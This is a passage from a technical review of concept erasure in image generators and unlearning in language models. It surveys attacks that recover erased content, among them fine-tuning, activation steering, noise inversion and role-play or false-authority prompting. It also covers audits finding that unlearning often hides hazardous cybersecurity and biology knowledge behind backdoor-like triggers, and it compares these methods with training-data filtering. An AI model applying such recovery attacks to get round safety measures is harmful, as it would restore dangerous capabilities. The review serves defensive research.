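People who download an image generator often train it further on their own pictures. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, tested whether this could undo erasure by accident. They applied seven erasure methods to two versions of Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned the resulting models on random material from the same broad category. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained only on pictures of other celebrities.

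On Stable Diffusion 1.4, a celebrity detector recognised the erased people in 14.4% of ESD's images before the fine-tuning and in 95.0% afterwards. The rate rose from 0% to 69.3% for EraseDiff, another method that retrains the model, and from 4.2% to 39.1% for MACE, which combines direct edits to cross-attention with further training. Pictures of other people can't teach a model a particular person's face, so this is some of the cleanest evidence that these methods had left the faces in the weights.

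Another task was to erase cars, ships and birds. After fine-tuning on other objects, the erased ones appeared in 99.0% of ESD's images, up from 19.2%, and in 99.5% of EraseDiff's, up from 0.2%. MACE's rate stayed below 5%. Iron Man returned less often, in 10% of ESD's images and 36.7% of EraseDiff's.

UCE's score barely changed, rising from 0.1% to 0.4% on celebrities and from 2.3% to 3.0% on objects, although UCE was the easiest method to undo with a learned embedding. UCE therefore firmly blocks one way to recover the concept but leaves others open. The likeliest reason, though this is a guess, is that UCE assigns a new output to the concept's name in one large step, which a little training on other names doesn't reverse, while ESD makes many small adjustments, which more small adjustments can cancel.

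UCE wasn't entirely safe from fine-tuning. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that some fine-tuned models drew an erased object when the prompt named a different one, such as a car in response to "airplane". This happened with ESD, UCE, MACE and another method, SDD, on at least one of the object tasks.

To explain why erased concepts return after fine-tuning, they analysed a simplified linear diffusion model. Erasure changes the weights along one set of directions, and fine-tuning changes them along another. If the two sets overlap at all, some of the concept comes back. The amount depends on the size of the overlap and on how easily the weights move in those directions. The result comes from a toy model, but it is consistent with the finding that training on other faces revives erased ones. Similarly, training language models on school mathematics weakens unlearning.

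A deliberate attacker can use pictures of the concept itself. In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) started from a few such images, blended their latents to make more, and trained a small adapter on the results. On prompts that had all produced nudity in the original model, the nudity detection rate rose from 20.4% to 68.3% for ESD, from 21.8% to 36.6% for UCE and from 7.7% to 24.7% for AdvUnlearn. Scissorhands, which retrains the weights most involved in the concept, stayed at zero, but its ordinary images were badly degraded. Because this attack trains on images of the erased concept, it is better evidence of how quickly the concept returns than of whether it was still there.

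### Adding the concept back inside the network

An attacker with the weights can also change the activations while the model runs, without changing the prompt or the weights. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) did this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These entries, called features, often correspond to something recognisable, such as fur or a wheel.

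Shi and colleagues trained their autoencoders only on the original model. They then compared pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "cat" and "dog", and looked for features that responded to the difference before erasure but not after it. Suppose a feature's response to "cat" exceeds its response to "dog" by 2.0 in the original model and by 0.5 in the edited one. The edit has kept a quarter of the contrast, so the feature gets a weight of 0.75, multiplied by a measure of how specific it is to cats. A few dozen top-scoring features make up a vector $\pi$ that holds their original contrasts, and the probe adds them to each activation $h$:

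$$h' = h + k\,\sigma \odot (W_d\,\pi)$$

Here $W_d$ turns features back into activations, $\sigma$ restores the scale of each channel, and $k$ sets the strength. The same addition applies to every test prompt, including scenes that were not used to choose the features.

Cats came back in 76% of the UCE model's images, 74% with ESD-x and only 10% with ESD-u. Bicycles came back in every image with all three. Nudity came back in 48% to 77% of images across five methods. As a control, Shi and colleagues put the same values on randomly chosen features. This usually recovered little or nothing, but it produced bicycles 44% of the time with one method, SDErasure.

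ESD-u's lower scores agree with Lu and colleagues' finding that learned embeddings recovered much less from ESD-u than from ESD-x. Editing the layers outside cross-attention appears to make a concept harder to recover.

The results were different for styles. Seurat's returned in up to 94% of images, but Van Gogh's in at most 15% and Monet's in none. Learned vectors had already recovered Van Gogh's style from ESD and UCE models, so these low rates don't show that it was removed. Shi and colleagues likewise say that their negative results apply only to the directions and strengths they tried. They are also cautious about their positive results, because the added direction comes from the original model and the edited network may be building a cat from the information it supplies. Some of the images also contained cat-like textures without a proper cat.

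### Recovery with no text at all

In *TINA*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked the erased model without using any text. They took a picture of the erased concept and searched for starting noise that would make the model produce that picture from a blank prompt.

Because DDIM adds no fresh noise, its steps can in principle run backwards from an image to the noise behind it. Each backward step has to satisfy

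$$z_t = a_t\,z_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)$$

where the noise schedule fixes $a_t$ and $b_t$, and $\varnothing$ is the blank prompt. The difficulty is that $z_t$ appears on both sides. The usual shortcut evaluates the network at $z_{t-1}$ instead. Take a single number with $z_{t-1} = 1$, $a_t = 0.9$ and $b_t = 0.5$, and a network that predicts 0.4 times its input. The shortcut gives $0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 1.1$, but the exact answer is 1.125. Over many steps without a prompt, such errors grow until the style is lost. TINA starts from the shortcut's answer and adjusts $z_t$ by gradient descent until the two sides match.

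*VisualErase* used *TINA+* (2026), a successor to this attack, alongside six text-based attacks. The table gives attack success rates for Van Gogh's style, in per cent. FID measures how much a large set of ordinary generated images differs from real photographs, so lower is better.

| Method | Artist's name | UnlearnDiffAtk | Learned embedding | TINA+ | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76 | 96 | 60 | 76 | 14.0 |
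| ESD | 2 | 32 | 8 | 60 | 14.5 |
| RECE | 18 | 64 | 40 | 72 | 13.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0 | 2 | 44 | 68 | 14.1 |
| STEREO | 0 | 0 | 4 | 46 | 15.8 |
| VisualErase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.7 |

STEREO blocked nearly all text attacks but not TINA+. The gap was wider when the target was Taylor Swift, with a success rate of zero for all six text attacks and 94% for TINA+.

Successful reconstruction doesn't prove that the visual knowledge persists, although Xiang and colleagues treat it as proof. The attacker already has the picture, and the starting noise for a Stable Diffusion image contains 16,384 numbers, compared with 768 in a word vector. That is enough to store the picture's own details, so a model that had never seen a Van Gogh might also rebuild one from suitable noise. In the nudity tests, TINA+ succeeded 42.4% of the time on the unedited model and 47.5% of the time on the model erased with STEREO.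 Because the erased model scored higher, the test can't be measuring only what erasure left behind.

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* gives some evidence that the noise it recovered did not itself contain the picture. That noise was as probable as ordinary noise, and noise that contained a whole picture would probably look unusual. Testing a model trained without the concept would again be the decisive control.

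Whatever its source, this kind of recovery is hard to prevent. *M-ErasureBench* (2025), a benchmark that extends testing beyond text prompts, found that inverted noise with full access to the model was the hardest condition to defend against. Its add-on defence, IRECE, disturbs the parts of the latent linked to the concept during generation. This cut recovery by up to 40%, but anyone with the weights can run the model without IRECE.

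### The methods that hold up best in late 2026

On the published numbers, the strongest eraser is VisualErase, the method in the last row of the table. It trains on pairs of pictures, one with the concept and one edited to take it out, such as a Van Gogh landscape and a realistic version of the same scene. Any noise prediction implies an estimate of the finished picture. VisualErase works out which prediction would imply the edited picture $z^{\text{ref}}$ when the input is a noisy version $z_t$ of the original:

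$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z^{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

It trains the model towards this target both with the original prompt and with a blank one. A retain loss keeps the model's predictions on the edited pictures close to those of a frozen copy.

Most of the improvement comes from training with the blank prompt. Training with the original prompt alone left TINA+ at 66%, while training with the blank prompt alone cut it to 2%. Training with both brought it to zero but raised FID to 22.0, and adding the retain loss lowered FID to 14.7. The distinction between avoidance and destruction would lead us to expect this, because the blank-prompt prediction governs the unprompted probability that ESD's training had left out.

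For Taylor Swift, no attack succeeded more than 8% of the time. Xiang and colleagues looked at the eight images the detector had counted as successes for three of the text attacks and found no real likeness in any. For nudity, the highest success rate was 0.1%. The drawbacks were a rise in FID from 14.0 to 15.5 for nudity and the work of preparing edited pairs, 1,000 of them for Van Gogh. Training on the Van Gogh pairs took about 14 minutes on one high-end processor, about half as long as STEREO took.

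STEREO is the best of the older methods, but how much it harms the rest of the model depends on the test. After it erased Van Gogh, FID on everyday scenes rose only from 14.0 to 15.8, which seems mild. Lu and colleagues reported 52.8% on unrelated objects, which seems much worse. Chatthee and colleagues argue that preserving concepts close to the target, such as Will Smith when the target is Barack Obama, remains unsolved, and that scores on general images can fail to reflect the damage.

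For nudity, *PEAK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is another contender. It used a sparse autoencoder to find the features tied to the concept, then trained the model's weights to suppress those features and keep the rest. A detector's count of exposed body parts fell from 582 to 6, the same as with STEREO, and image quality suffered less than with STEREO. Three sets of adversarial prompts succeeded 5.6% of the time on average, compared with 96.5% on the original model. All of those attacks used text, and STEREO had also looked nearly perfect against text attacks.

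VisualErase has been tested against a wider range of attacks, but the same researchers designed both the defence and its hardest test, which they ran only on Stable Diffusion 1.4. None of the seven attacks trains the erased model further. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning brought erased celebrities back with six of the seven erasure methods they tried, so it is the obvious next test for VisualErase.

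## The 2026 audits of unlearned language models

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, posted on 23 November 2026, Jasmine Shone of Anthropic's Fellows Program and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic audited unlearned language models that other researchers had made public. All the models had gone through unlearning on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined how each method had lowered the scores and whether the models still contained the facts. They concluded that most of the methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

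Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study. That result depends on a change in how the test scores an answer.

### Scoring the text of each answer

A WMDP question lists four options labelled A to D, and the usual test checks which letter the model picks. To answer correctly, the model has to recall the fact and then match it to a letter. Unlearning could break either step, and either failure would push the score towards 25%.

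The other test leaves out the letters and compares the probabilities the model gives to each answer's text. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

An unlearned model might be asked a harmless multiple-choice question, such as which port number encrypted web pages normally use. If it gives each of the four answer letters a probability of 0.25, it seems to be guessing. But if it also gives the text "443" a probability of 0.12 and the three wrong numbers 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, the right number is still six times as likely as the next most likely one.

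The measure compares the probability of the right answer with those of wrong ones, so the right answer can be unlikely overall. A model that would almost certainly write gibberish can still assign the right answer ten times the probability of any wrong one. The measure is therefore useful for methods such as RMU, which often leave a model unable to write a sensible reply about the erased subject.

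The length and wording of an answer can also distort this measure. Multiplying more probabilities gives a smaller number, so long answers tend to rank lower, and a right answer may rank first only because its wording sounds natural. A model with no knowledge of cybersecurity would therefore rank some right answers first, perhaps more often than one time in four. But wording would have to decide more than half of the questions to explain the result for the 14 models, which seems unlikely.

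### A trigger and a late block

To see how the methods hid the answers, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in an unlearned model with the same neuron in the original. A neuron here is one unit of a feed-forward layer. Its activation $a_i$ depends on the text, and the layer uses it to scale a fixed vector $w_i$, which it adds to the running sum $h$ that passes through the network:

$$\Delta^{\text{FFN}} = \sum_i a_i(h)\,w_i$$

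Each vector is the same for every text, so researchers can describe what a neuron adds to the output and see where unlearning has changed it.

Shone and Dunlap found two mechanisms. In the first, text about the erased subject disrupts the model's internal computation, so the model can't use its knowledge of that subject. They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which here is any text about cybersecurity. RMU's training loss rewards almost exactly this behaviour, since it pushes activations towards noise on hazardous text and keeps them close to their original values on other text. The effect also resembles avoidance in image generators, which steer away from a concept they can still draw.

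According to 新智元, the methods that looked best on the multiple-choice test were of this kind. If so, a method's WMDP ranking partly reflects how thoroughly it disrupts the model when the subject comes up.

In the second mechanism, the answer seems to take shape partway through the layers, and the last layers then suppress it. 新智元 lists four methods that work this way: gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO), and TAR.

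That finding fits poorly with some earlier results. Łucki and colleagues had found NPO harder to undo than RMU and took this as a sign of deeper unlearning. TAR had withstood retraining longest among the unlearning methods that Rosati and colleagues tested. If NPO and TAR mainly block an answer the model has already worked out, resistance to an attack is a poor guide to whether the knowledge is gone. The comparison is loose, because both earlier studies tested biology knowledge and used other copies of the models.

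### Which models may have lost the facts

Some of the nine models left out of the count probably retained the facts too. Models unlearned with K-FADE and CUT (the early version of RMU) ranked the right answer first only 32% to 47% of the time, so they are presumably among the nine. 新智元 reports that this share rose to between 72% and 84% after the researchers intervened inside the models. Most of the facts must still have been in the weights, so the figure of 14 is better read as a minimum.

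For the remaining models, a low ranking could mean that the facts are gone, that the training hid them in a way this test doesn't reach, or that the training damaged the model so badly that its rankings mean little. None of the 23 can be confidently identified as having forgotten the facts.

A companion study gives some idea of what real loss would look like. Each fact depended on many neurons. For 15 of the 18 facts the researchers tried to delete, they had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons. When they interfered with the neurons behind the fact that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model instead named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. By contrast, most of the audited models still contained the right answer.

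The same study shows why precise deletion is difficult. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron responded to questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and to questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushed the output towards the word "John". Removing that neuron to erase knowledge of the program would also weaken the model's answer about the Gospel.

### Fictional authors under hostile questioning

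Ordinary users often lack the access needed to measure probabilities. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested what an attacker could recover with prompts alone. They posted the paper in August, and Microsoft Research presented it to a wider audience at the end of November in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026).

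They used TOFU, a benchmark with 200 fictional authors and 20 questions about each. They first trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 4,000 questions and answers, then applied six unlearning methods to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO change the model's weights. AltPO trains the model towards plausible alternative answers as well as away from the true ones. SPUL and ICUL leave the weights unchanged. SPUL learns a set of vectors to place before the question, and ICUL puts examples in the prompt, including a wrong answer to the question being asked.

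The usual measure of success on TOFU is forget quality, the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's behaviour on the forgotten questions with that of a model never trained on them. A value near 1 means the test found practically no difference between the two.

For the attack, another language model wrote questions to draw out the forgotten facts, using eight styles such as role-play, false claims of authority and passages to complete. A judge model rated from 0 to 1 how much of the true answer each reply revealed, and the attacking model revised its failed attempts. Gupta and colleagues counted any rating above 0.2 as a leak. They attacked only the four methods that change the weights, and only the versions made to forget two authors, so the attack covered 40 questions.

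| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | Forget quality, 20 authors | Leakage, all attacks (%) | Leakage, multiple-choice attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7 | 50.0 |
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8 | 47.5 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3 | 45.0 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3 | 70.0 |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.006 | – | – |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.001 | – | – |

Before unlearning, the model leaked 87.5% of the time. After unlearning with SimNPO, it still leaked 74.7% of the time, despite an almost perfect forget quality of 0.999. Deeb and Roger had found that facts added by a short round of training are easier to remove than facts from a model's original training, so these fictional biographies should have been fairly easy to remove.

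For every unlearning method, the multiple-choice attack recovered the least knowledge, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that a restricted answer format may make recovery harder. WMDP uses multiple choice, so this result is another reason to doubt that low WMDP scores mean a model has lost the knowledge.

The high forget quality is less impressive than it looks, because a statistical test with only 40 questions can easily miss a real difference. The number of questions may also explain part of the collapse of SPUL and ICUL as the number of forgotten authors grew, since a test with 400 questions picks up differences that a test with 40 would miss. By SPUL's own measure, accuracy on the forgotten questions fell only from 64.1% to 59.5%.

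The leakage figures are probably too high, though, because a rating of 0.2 is a low threshold and reworking failed attempts gives a lenient judge more chances to find a leak. A person checked ten of the replies and agreed with the judge on seven. In one of the other three, SimNPO's model gave an author's parents' jobs as architect and journalist. The correct answer was florist and game developer, but the judge rated the reply 0.739.

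Some facts are also easy to guess. The paper's main example of recovery is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might infer from the name. A model that had never seen these authors would get some such questions right, and running the same attack on one would have given a baseline. This would have taken little extra work, since measuring forget quality already requires such a model. Without that baseline, the gap between 74.7% and 87.5% doesn't show what fraction of the facts survived.

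Guessing can't explain everything, and at least some of the forgotten text was clearly still available. The AltPO model also stated, almost in the words of its training data, that the same author had won the Prix Goncourt. Across all 1,280 attacked replies, the judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.924 with the overlap in wording between the reply and the true answer.

The methods also tended to leak on different questions. The correlation between any two methods' leakage ratings was at most 0.29. This suggests that the methods differ in which facts they cover well, although noise in the ratings would also lower the correlations.

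When Gupta and colleagues translated the 40 questions into seven other languages, 2.95% of the replies counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because the translated questions used no adversarial tricks and the researchers scored the replies by overlap in wording instead of using the judge.

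The low rates may reflect the model and the scoring more than forgetting. Llama learned the biographies in English, and a small model might struggle to answer in Hindi even before unlearning. The rates were also almost identical for all four methods, which would be odd if they measured how well each method had worked. The study does suggest that switching languages alone is a weak attack on this model. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether the results would hold for larger models or real personal information.

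### What counts as a recovered answer

The judge's mistakes raise the question of whether a right answer in any recovery test means that usable knowledge has come back. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a project from a BlueDot Impact course posted on the forum LessWrong, examined this by reading what the models wrote. It used six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each unlearned on WMDP's biology questions with a different method.

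An intervention on the RMU model's activations raised its biology score from 28.0% to 53.9%, while the original model scored 73.2%. But in a sample of questions where the RMU model's answer had changed, only 40% of the replies gave sound reasoning for the right option. The figure was 47% for a variant called ILU-RMU. The rest contradicted the chosen option or gave no real support for it.

Unlearning itself accounts for much of this incoherence. On questions that the two models had answered correctly all along, only 63% and 60% of the replies gave sound reasoning. The samples were small, but they suggest that a recovered multiple-choice score can overstate how much usable knowledge an attacker gets back. A damaged model may still hold a fact that it can no longer explain, so these results don't show that the knowledge was gone.

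The project also tested whether unlearning works by teaching a model to refuse. The ILU-RMU model refused 98% of a set of harmful requests. Switching off this behaviour cut refusals to zero but raised the biology score by at most 1.4 percentage points, so in that model, at least, unlearning had hidden the knowledge in some other way.

Another method, IDK-AP, had the side effect of reducing Llama's refusal rate on the harmful requests from 98% to zero. Neither WMDP nor MMLU would detect this change, so a developer who checked only those two scores could release a model that had become less safe in other areas.

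GradDiff combines gradient ascent with a retain loss. Its model scored only 26.4% on biology, but this mostly reflected general damage rather than successful unlearning. The model also scored 24.9% on MMLU, no better than guessing. After some further training on unrelated material, both scores rose together, biology to 54.1% and MMLU to 54.7%.

### Separating targeted forgetting from general damage

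Comparing a biology score with MMLU reveals a severely damaged model like GradDiff's, but it can miss harm to subjects close to the target. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) measure which areas of a model's knowledge an edit has affected. Their method, TRIAGE, uses three collections of text: the material to forget, harmless material from the same field, and general text from Wikipedia.

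For each collection $C$, TRIAGE estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight $\theta_i$. It takes the gradient of the ordinary training loss $L$ on each text $x$, squares it and averages the results:

$$F_i(C;\theta) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

If a weight has gradients of 1, −2 and 2 on three texts, its sensitivity is $(1+4+4)/3 = 3$. TRIAGE then compares the sensitivities before and after unlearning, where $\theta'$ stands for the edited weights:

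$$\Delta(C) = \frac{\|F(C;\theta) - F(C;\theta')\|}{\|F(C;\theta)\|} \times 100\%$$

If unlearning lowered the sensitivity in the example from 3 to 2.4, the shift for that weight alone would be 20%. A well-targeted edit should produce a large shift on the forget material and much smaller shifts on the other two collections.

TRIAGE sorts edited models into four classes by their shifts on the forget material, harmless material from the same field, and general text. If every shift is below 1.5%, the edit has done practically nothing. If the shift on general text is more than 1% and at least three quarters of the larger of the other two shifts, the edit is globally destructive. Otherwise, the edit is partially localised if the shift is larger on the forget material than on the harmless material, and collateral dominant if not.

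On Llama-3.1-8B with WMDP, RMU's shifts were 7.05% on the forget material, 6.04% on harmless text from the same fields and 0.24% on general text, which makes it partially localised. A variant, Adaptive-RMU, had shifts of 6.43%, 6.62% and 0.50%, which makes it collateral dominant. The distinction between the two classes is unreliable here because the 6.04% and 6.62% figures each have an uncertainty of more than one percentage point, larger than the gap that decides the class.

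The effect of both methods on neighbouring material is clearer. After RMU, the model's perplexity on harmless biology and cybersecurity text rose to about 100 times its earlier level, while its perplexity on general text didn't change. This matches the exam scores in the original RMU study, but TRIAGE doesn't require an exam on each neighbouring subject.

Ataee and Triantafillou applied TRIAGE to 12 methods, four models and three benchmarks. They found that methods with similar forgetting scores could change a model in very different ways. The same method could also fall into different classes on different models or benchmarks, so a class describes only one edited model, not the method in general.

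TRIAGE also can't show whether the knowledge is gone, and Ataee and Triantafillou say that a large shift isn't proof of removal. A method that hides answers behind a trigger would change the model's sensitivity on the forget material while leaving the facts in place. TRIAGE puts RMU in a fairly good class, but RMU is still among the easiest methods to undo.

### Networks small enough to read

The July 2026 survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* found no standard framework that reliably distinguishes suppression from genuine forgetting, and no standard benchmark that tests unlearned models against an attacker who has the weights and adapts to the unlearning method. Such testing is difficult partly because researchers have to infer what a large language model's weights hold from its behaviour, its activations or the results of an attack.

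Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) avoided the difficulty in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* by studying two-layer networks. A recent framework called combinatorial interpretability lets researchers read the knowledge in such a network directly from its weights. Niv Cohen, one of the four researchers, had earlier helped to defeat concept erasure in image generators.

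They ran standard unlearning methods on these small networks and checked whether each method had removed a target concept or only stopped the network from expressing it. They then tried several kinds of fine-tuning to see how easily the concept came back. With this design, when an attack recovers nothing, researchers can read the weights to see whether the concept is gone or the attack was too weak.

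A two-layer network is less realistic than a large language model. It is too shallow to contain a block that acts late in a long chain of layers, which is one of the two mechanisms in the models unlearned on WMDP. Its concepts are also far simpler than a working knowledge of cybersecurity. A method that fails to remove a concept from such a small network would be unlikely to work in a large model, but success wouldn't show that the method works at scale.

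## Leaving the material out of training

A developer can also keep unwanted material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This approach, called pretraining filtering, takes far more computation than editing a finished model, because the developer has to retrain the model whenever the material to be excluded changes. It also works only if the developer can find the material among billions of pictures or documents, and if the model can't infer it from the remaining data.

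### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, after training it from scratch on a part of LAION-5B that it had filtered for pornography. The filter used a classifier that estimates the probability that a picture is unsafe, and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives the cut-off as 0.1. The filter would therefore discard a holiday photograph with a score of 0.3, even though that score means the photograph is probably harmless. Microsoft's *stabilityai stable diffusion 2 1*, a copy of the card for the next version, describes the 0.1 setting as conservative. The filter presumably removed many ordinary pictures of people, since a pornography classifier is likely to give intermediate scores to swimwear, sport and figure painting.

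Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, defended the change as a way to protect children. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that he wrote that an open model could not contain both children and sexual content, so one of them had to be removed. He seems to have reasoned that an image generator can combine things it has only seen separately, and that a company has no control over a model once people have downloaded it. Some users objected, as they had to restrictions at OpenAI and Midjourney.

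Version 2.1 followed within weeks, with a much looser filter. Stability AI's *stable diffusion 2 1 base* gives the new cut-off as 0.98, which removes only the pictures that the classifier is almost certain about. The holiday photograph would now stay in, as would a picture with a score of 0.9. Stability AI took the 512-pixel version of 2.0, which had trained for 1.4 million steps, and trained it for another 220,000 (about 16% more) on the less filtered data. Anyone with the weights and a collection of pictures can extend a filtered model's training in the same way.

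Even the strict filter left a good deal of nudity. In Gandikota and colleagues' comparison, version 2.0 produced roughly half as many flagged images as version 1.4, while ESD-u cut the number by more than four fifths. The filter may not account for the whole drop, because version 2.0 was also a new model. One likely reason so much nudity remained is that the filter targeted pornography, while the detector flagged exposed bodies, which a model can also learn about from paintings and beach photographs.

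By that measure, editing the trained model worked better than filtering the training data, and it took a small fraction of the compute. But the comparison used ordinary prompts, and later attacks got ESD models to produce nudity again. A fairer comparison would run the same attacks on Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data.

### Filtering biology out of a language model

The best control for an unlearning experiment is a copy of the model trained without the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several such language models of the same design, with different amounts of hazardous biology filtered out of their data. The study appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

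O'Brien and colleagues' filter has two stages. The first checks each training document for key terms, which a language model extracted from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, are kept without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, separates the hazardous documents from the rest. An article about pathogens in drinking water, for example, might be flagged in the first stage but kept in the second. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the language model.

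Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which contained more scientific and instructional text. The researchers compared two filters:

- The strong filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word list caught, 8.42% of the documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the last.
- The weak filter did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the last phase, where it dropped 4.96%.

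The filtered models saw a little of their remaining text twice, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology test, well above chance. They therefore used two stricter versions. One has the 868 multiple-choice questions left after they dropped those that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and scores the text of each answer separately. It also corrects for length, which deals with one of the problems in Shone and Dunlap's similar measure.

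For comparison, they applied a method called circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking resembles RMU, but on hazardous text it pushes each activation to be at right angles to its original value, instead of pushing them all towards one point. For example, if a token's activation had been $(1, 0)$, then $(0, 1)$ would meet this goal, because it has no component in the original direction. A second version added latent adversarial training, in which an adversary alters the activations to bring hazardous answers back and the model learns to resist those changes.

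Without an attack, neither filtering nor circuit breaking was clearly better. Filtering did slightly better when the test compared answer texts, where the filtered models scored no better than chance, and circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions.

When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. Since the same articles didn't improve the filtered models' scores, they can't have taught the circuit-broken model much about the WMDP questions. This makes the experiment close to the ideal test of removal.

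The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the biology forget set itself, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models with existing post-training defences, most of which fail within a few hundred steps. Rosati and colleagues' step counts showed the same ordering. This attack mainly measures how long a filtered model takes to learn hazardous biology, or how long it takes to uncover that knowledge in an unlearned model.

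In absolute terms, 10,000 steps isn't much. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. Even WMDP was expensive to make, and a collection of truly dangerous text would need rarer expertise. No one knows how much such text an attacker would need.

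An attack that altered the filtered models' activations had more success. It raised their multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, but had no such effect when the test scored the text of the answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it brought out a general skill at multiple-choice tests and little knowledge of biology. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack.

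### What filtering cost and what it left

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge, even though the strong filter had removed about one document in twelve. O'Brien and colleagues measured general knowledge with MMLU, excluding its four biology subjects. They scored high-school and college biology separately and left virology and medical genetics out of both scores because those two overlap heavily with WMDP. This was a sensible way to avoid counting the intended loss of knowledge as a side effect. But RMU did some of its worst damage in virology, and a filter built on a list of words such as "pathogen" might well do the same. The researchers warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

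A filtered model can still use information left out of its training when that information appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues, with a language model's help, wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set. Each question was hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract, as it might if the model had a search tool.

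Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts the processing of hazardous text wherever the text comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the prompt included the abstract. But every defence failed against fine-tuning combined with the abstracts.

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that looking facts up in this way would help an attacker much, because anyone with the search tool could read the papers without a model. That seems right for a single fact in one abstract, but less convincing for a task that involves combining many papers the attacker couldn't follow alone. Their questions didn't test such tasks. They also see a use for the same ability when a company runs the model itself. The company could filter the training data, then give only trusted users a version connected to a database of the missing material.

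Filtering has worked less well on behaviour than on facts. Earlier studies removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, and some of the resulting models were easier to jailbreak than models trained on everything. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, which a filter can remove. A tendency to insult people or go along with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge and can develop from almost any text. Nudity in pictures may be more like these tendencies, since a generator can learn what bodies look like from a vast range of ordinary images. That would fit Stable Diffusion 2.0's middling result, though the filters in the two studies also differed greatly in quality and purpose.

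### Training against the subject from the start

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether teaching a filtered model false information would make it harder to retrain on the missing subject. They had a language model rewrite the biology forget set with errors, and mixed the results into the last phase of training. At best, this made the models slightly slower to learn the real subject, and it often raised their WMDP scores. They think the false documents may have made the models familiar enough with biology to guess well.

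In November, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reported better results with gradient ascent, the crude method that tends to wreck a finished model. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and trained models of up to about one billion parameters. They used a classifier to rank the training documents by medical content, then removed the top-ranked ones until they had taken out 20% of all tokens. They then trained the models against the most medical quarter of the removed text.

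Most steps of DETER are ordinary training on the retained text $R$. After every 50 of them comes one step in the opposite direction on the medical text $F$. If $\ell$ is the usual next-token loss and $\eta$ the learning rate, the two kinds of step are, in simplified form,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla\ell(R) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla\ell(F)$$

The number $c$ sets the strength of the suppression, and was 5 in most of the main experiments and 3 for the largest model. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that gradient ascent works here because ordinary training continues alongside it and keeps pulling the model back towards useful predictions on everything else. They compared it with six gentler objectives on their smallest model, and gradient ascent gave the best balance between resistance and general ability.

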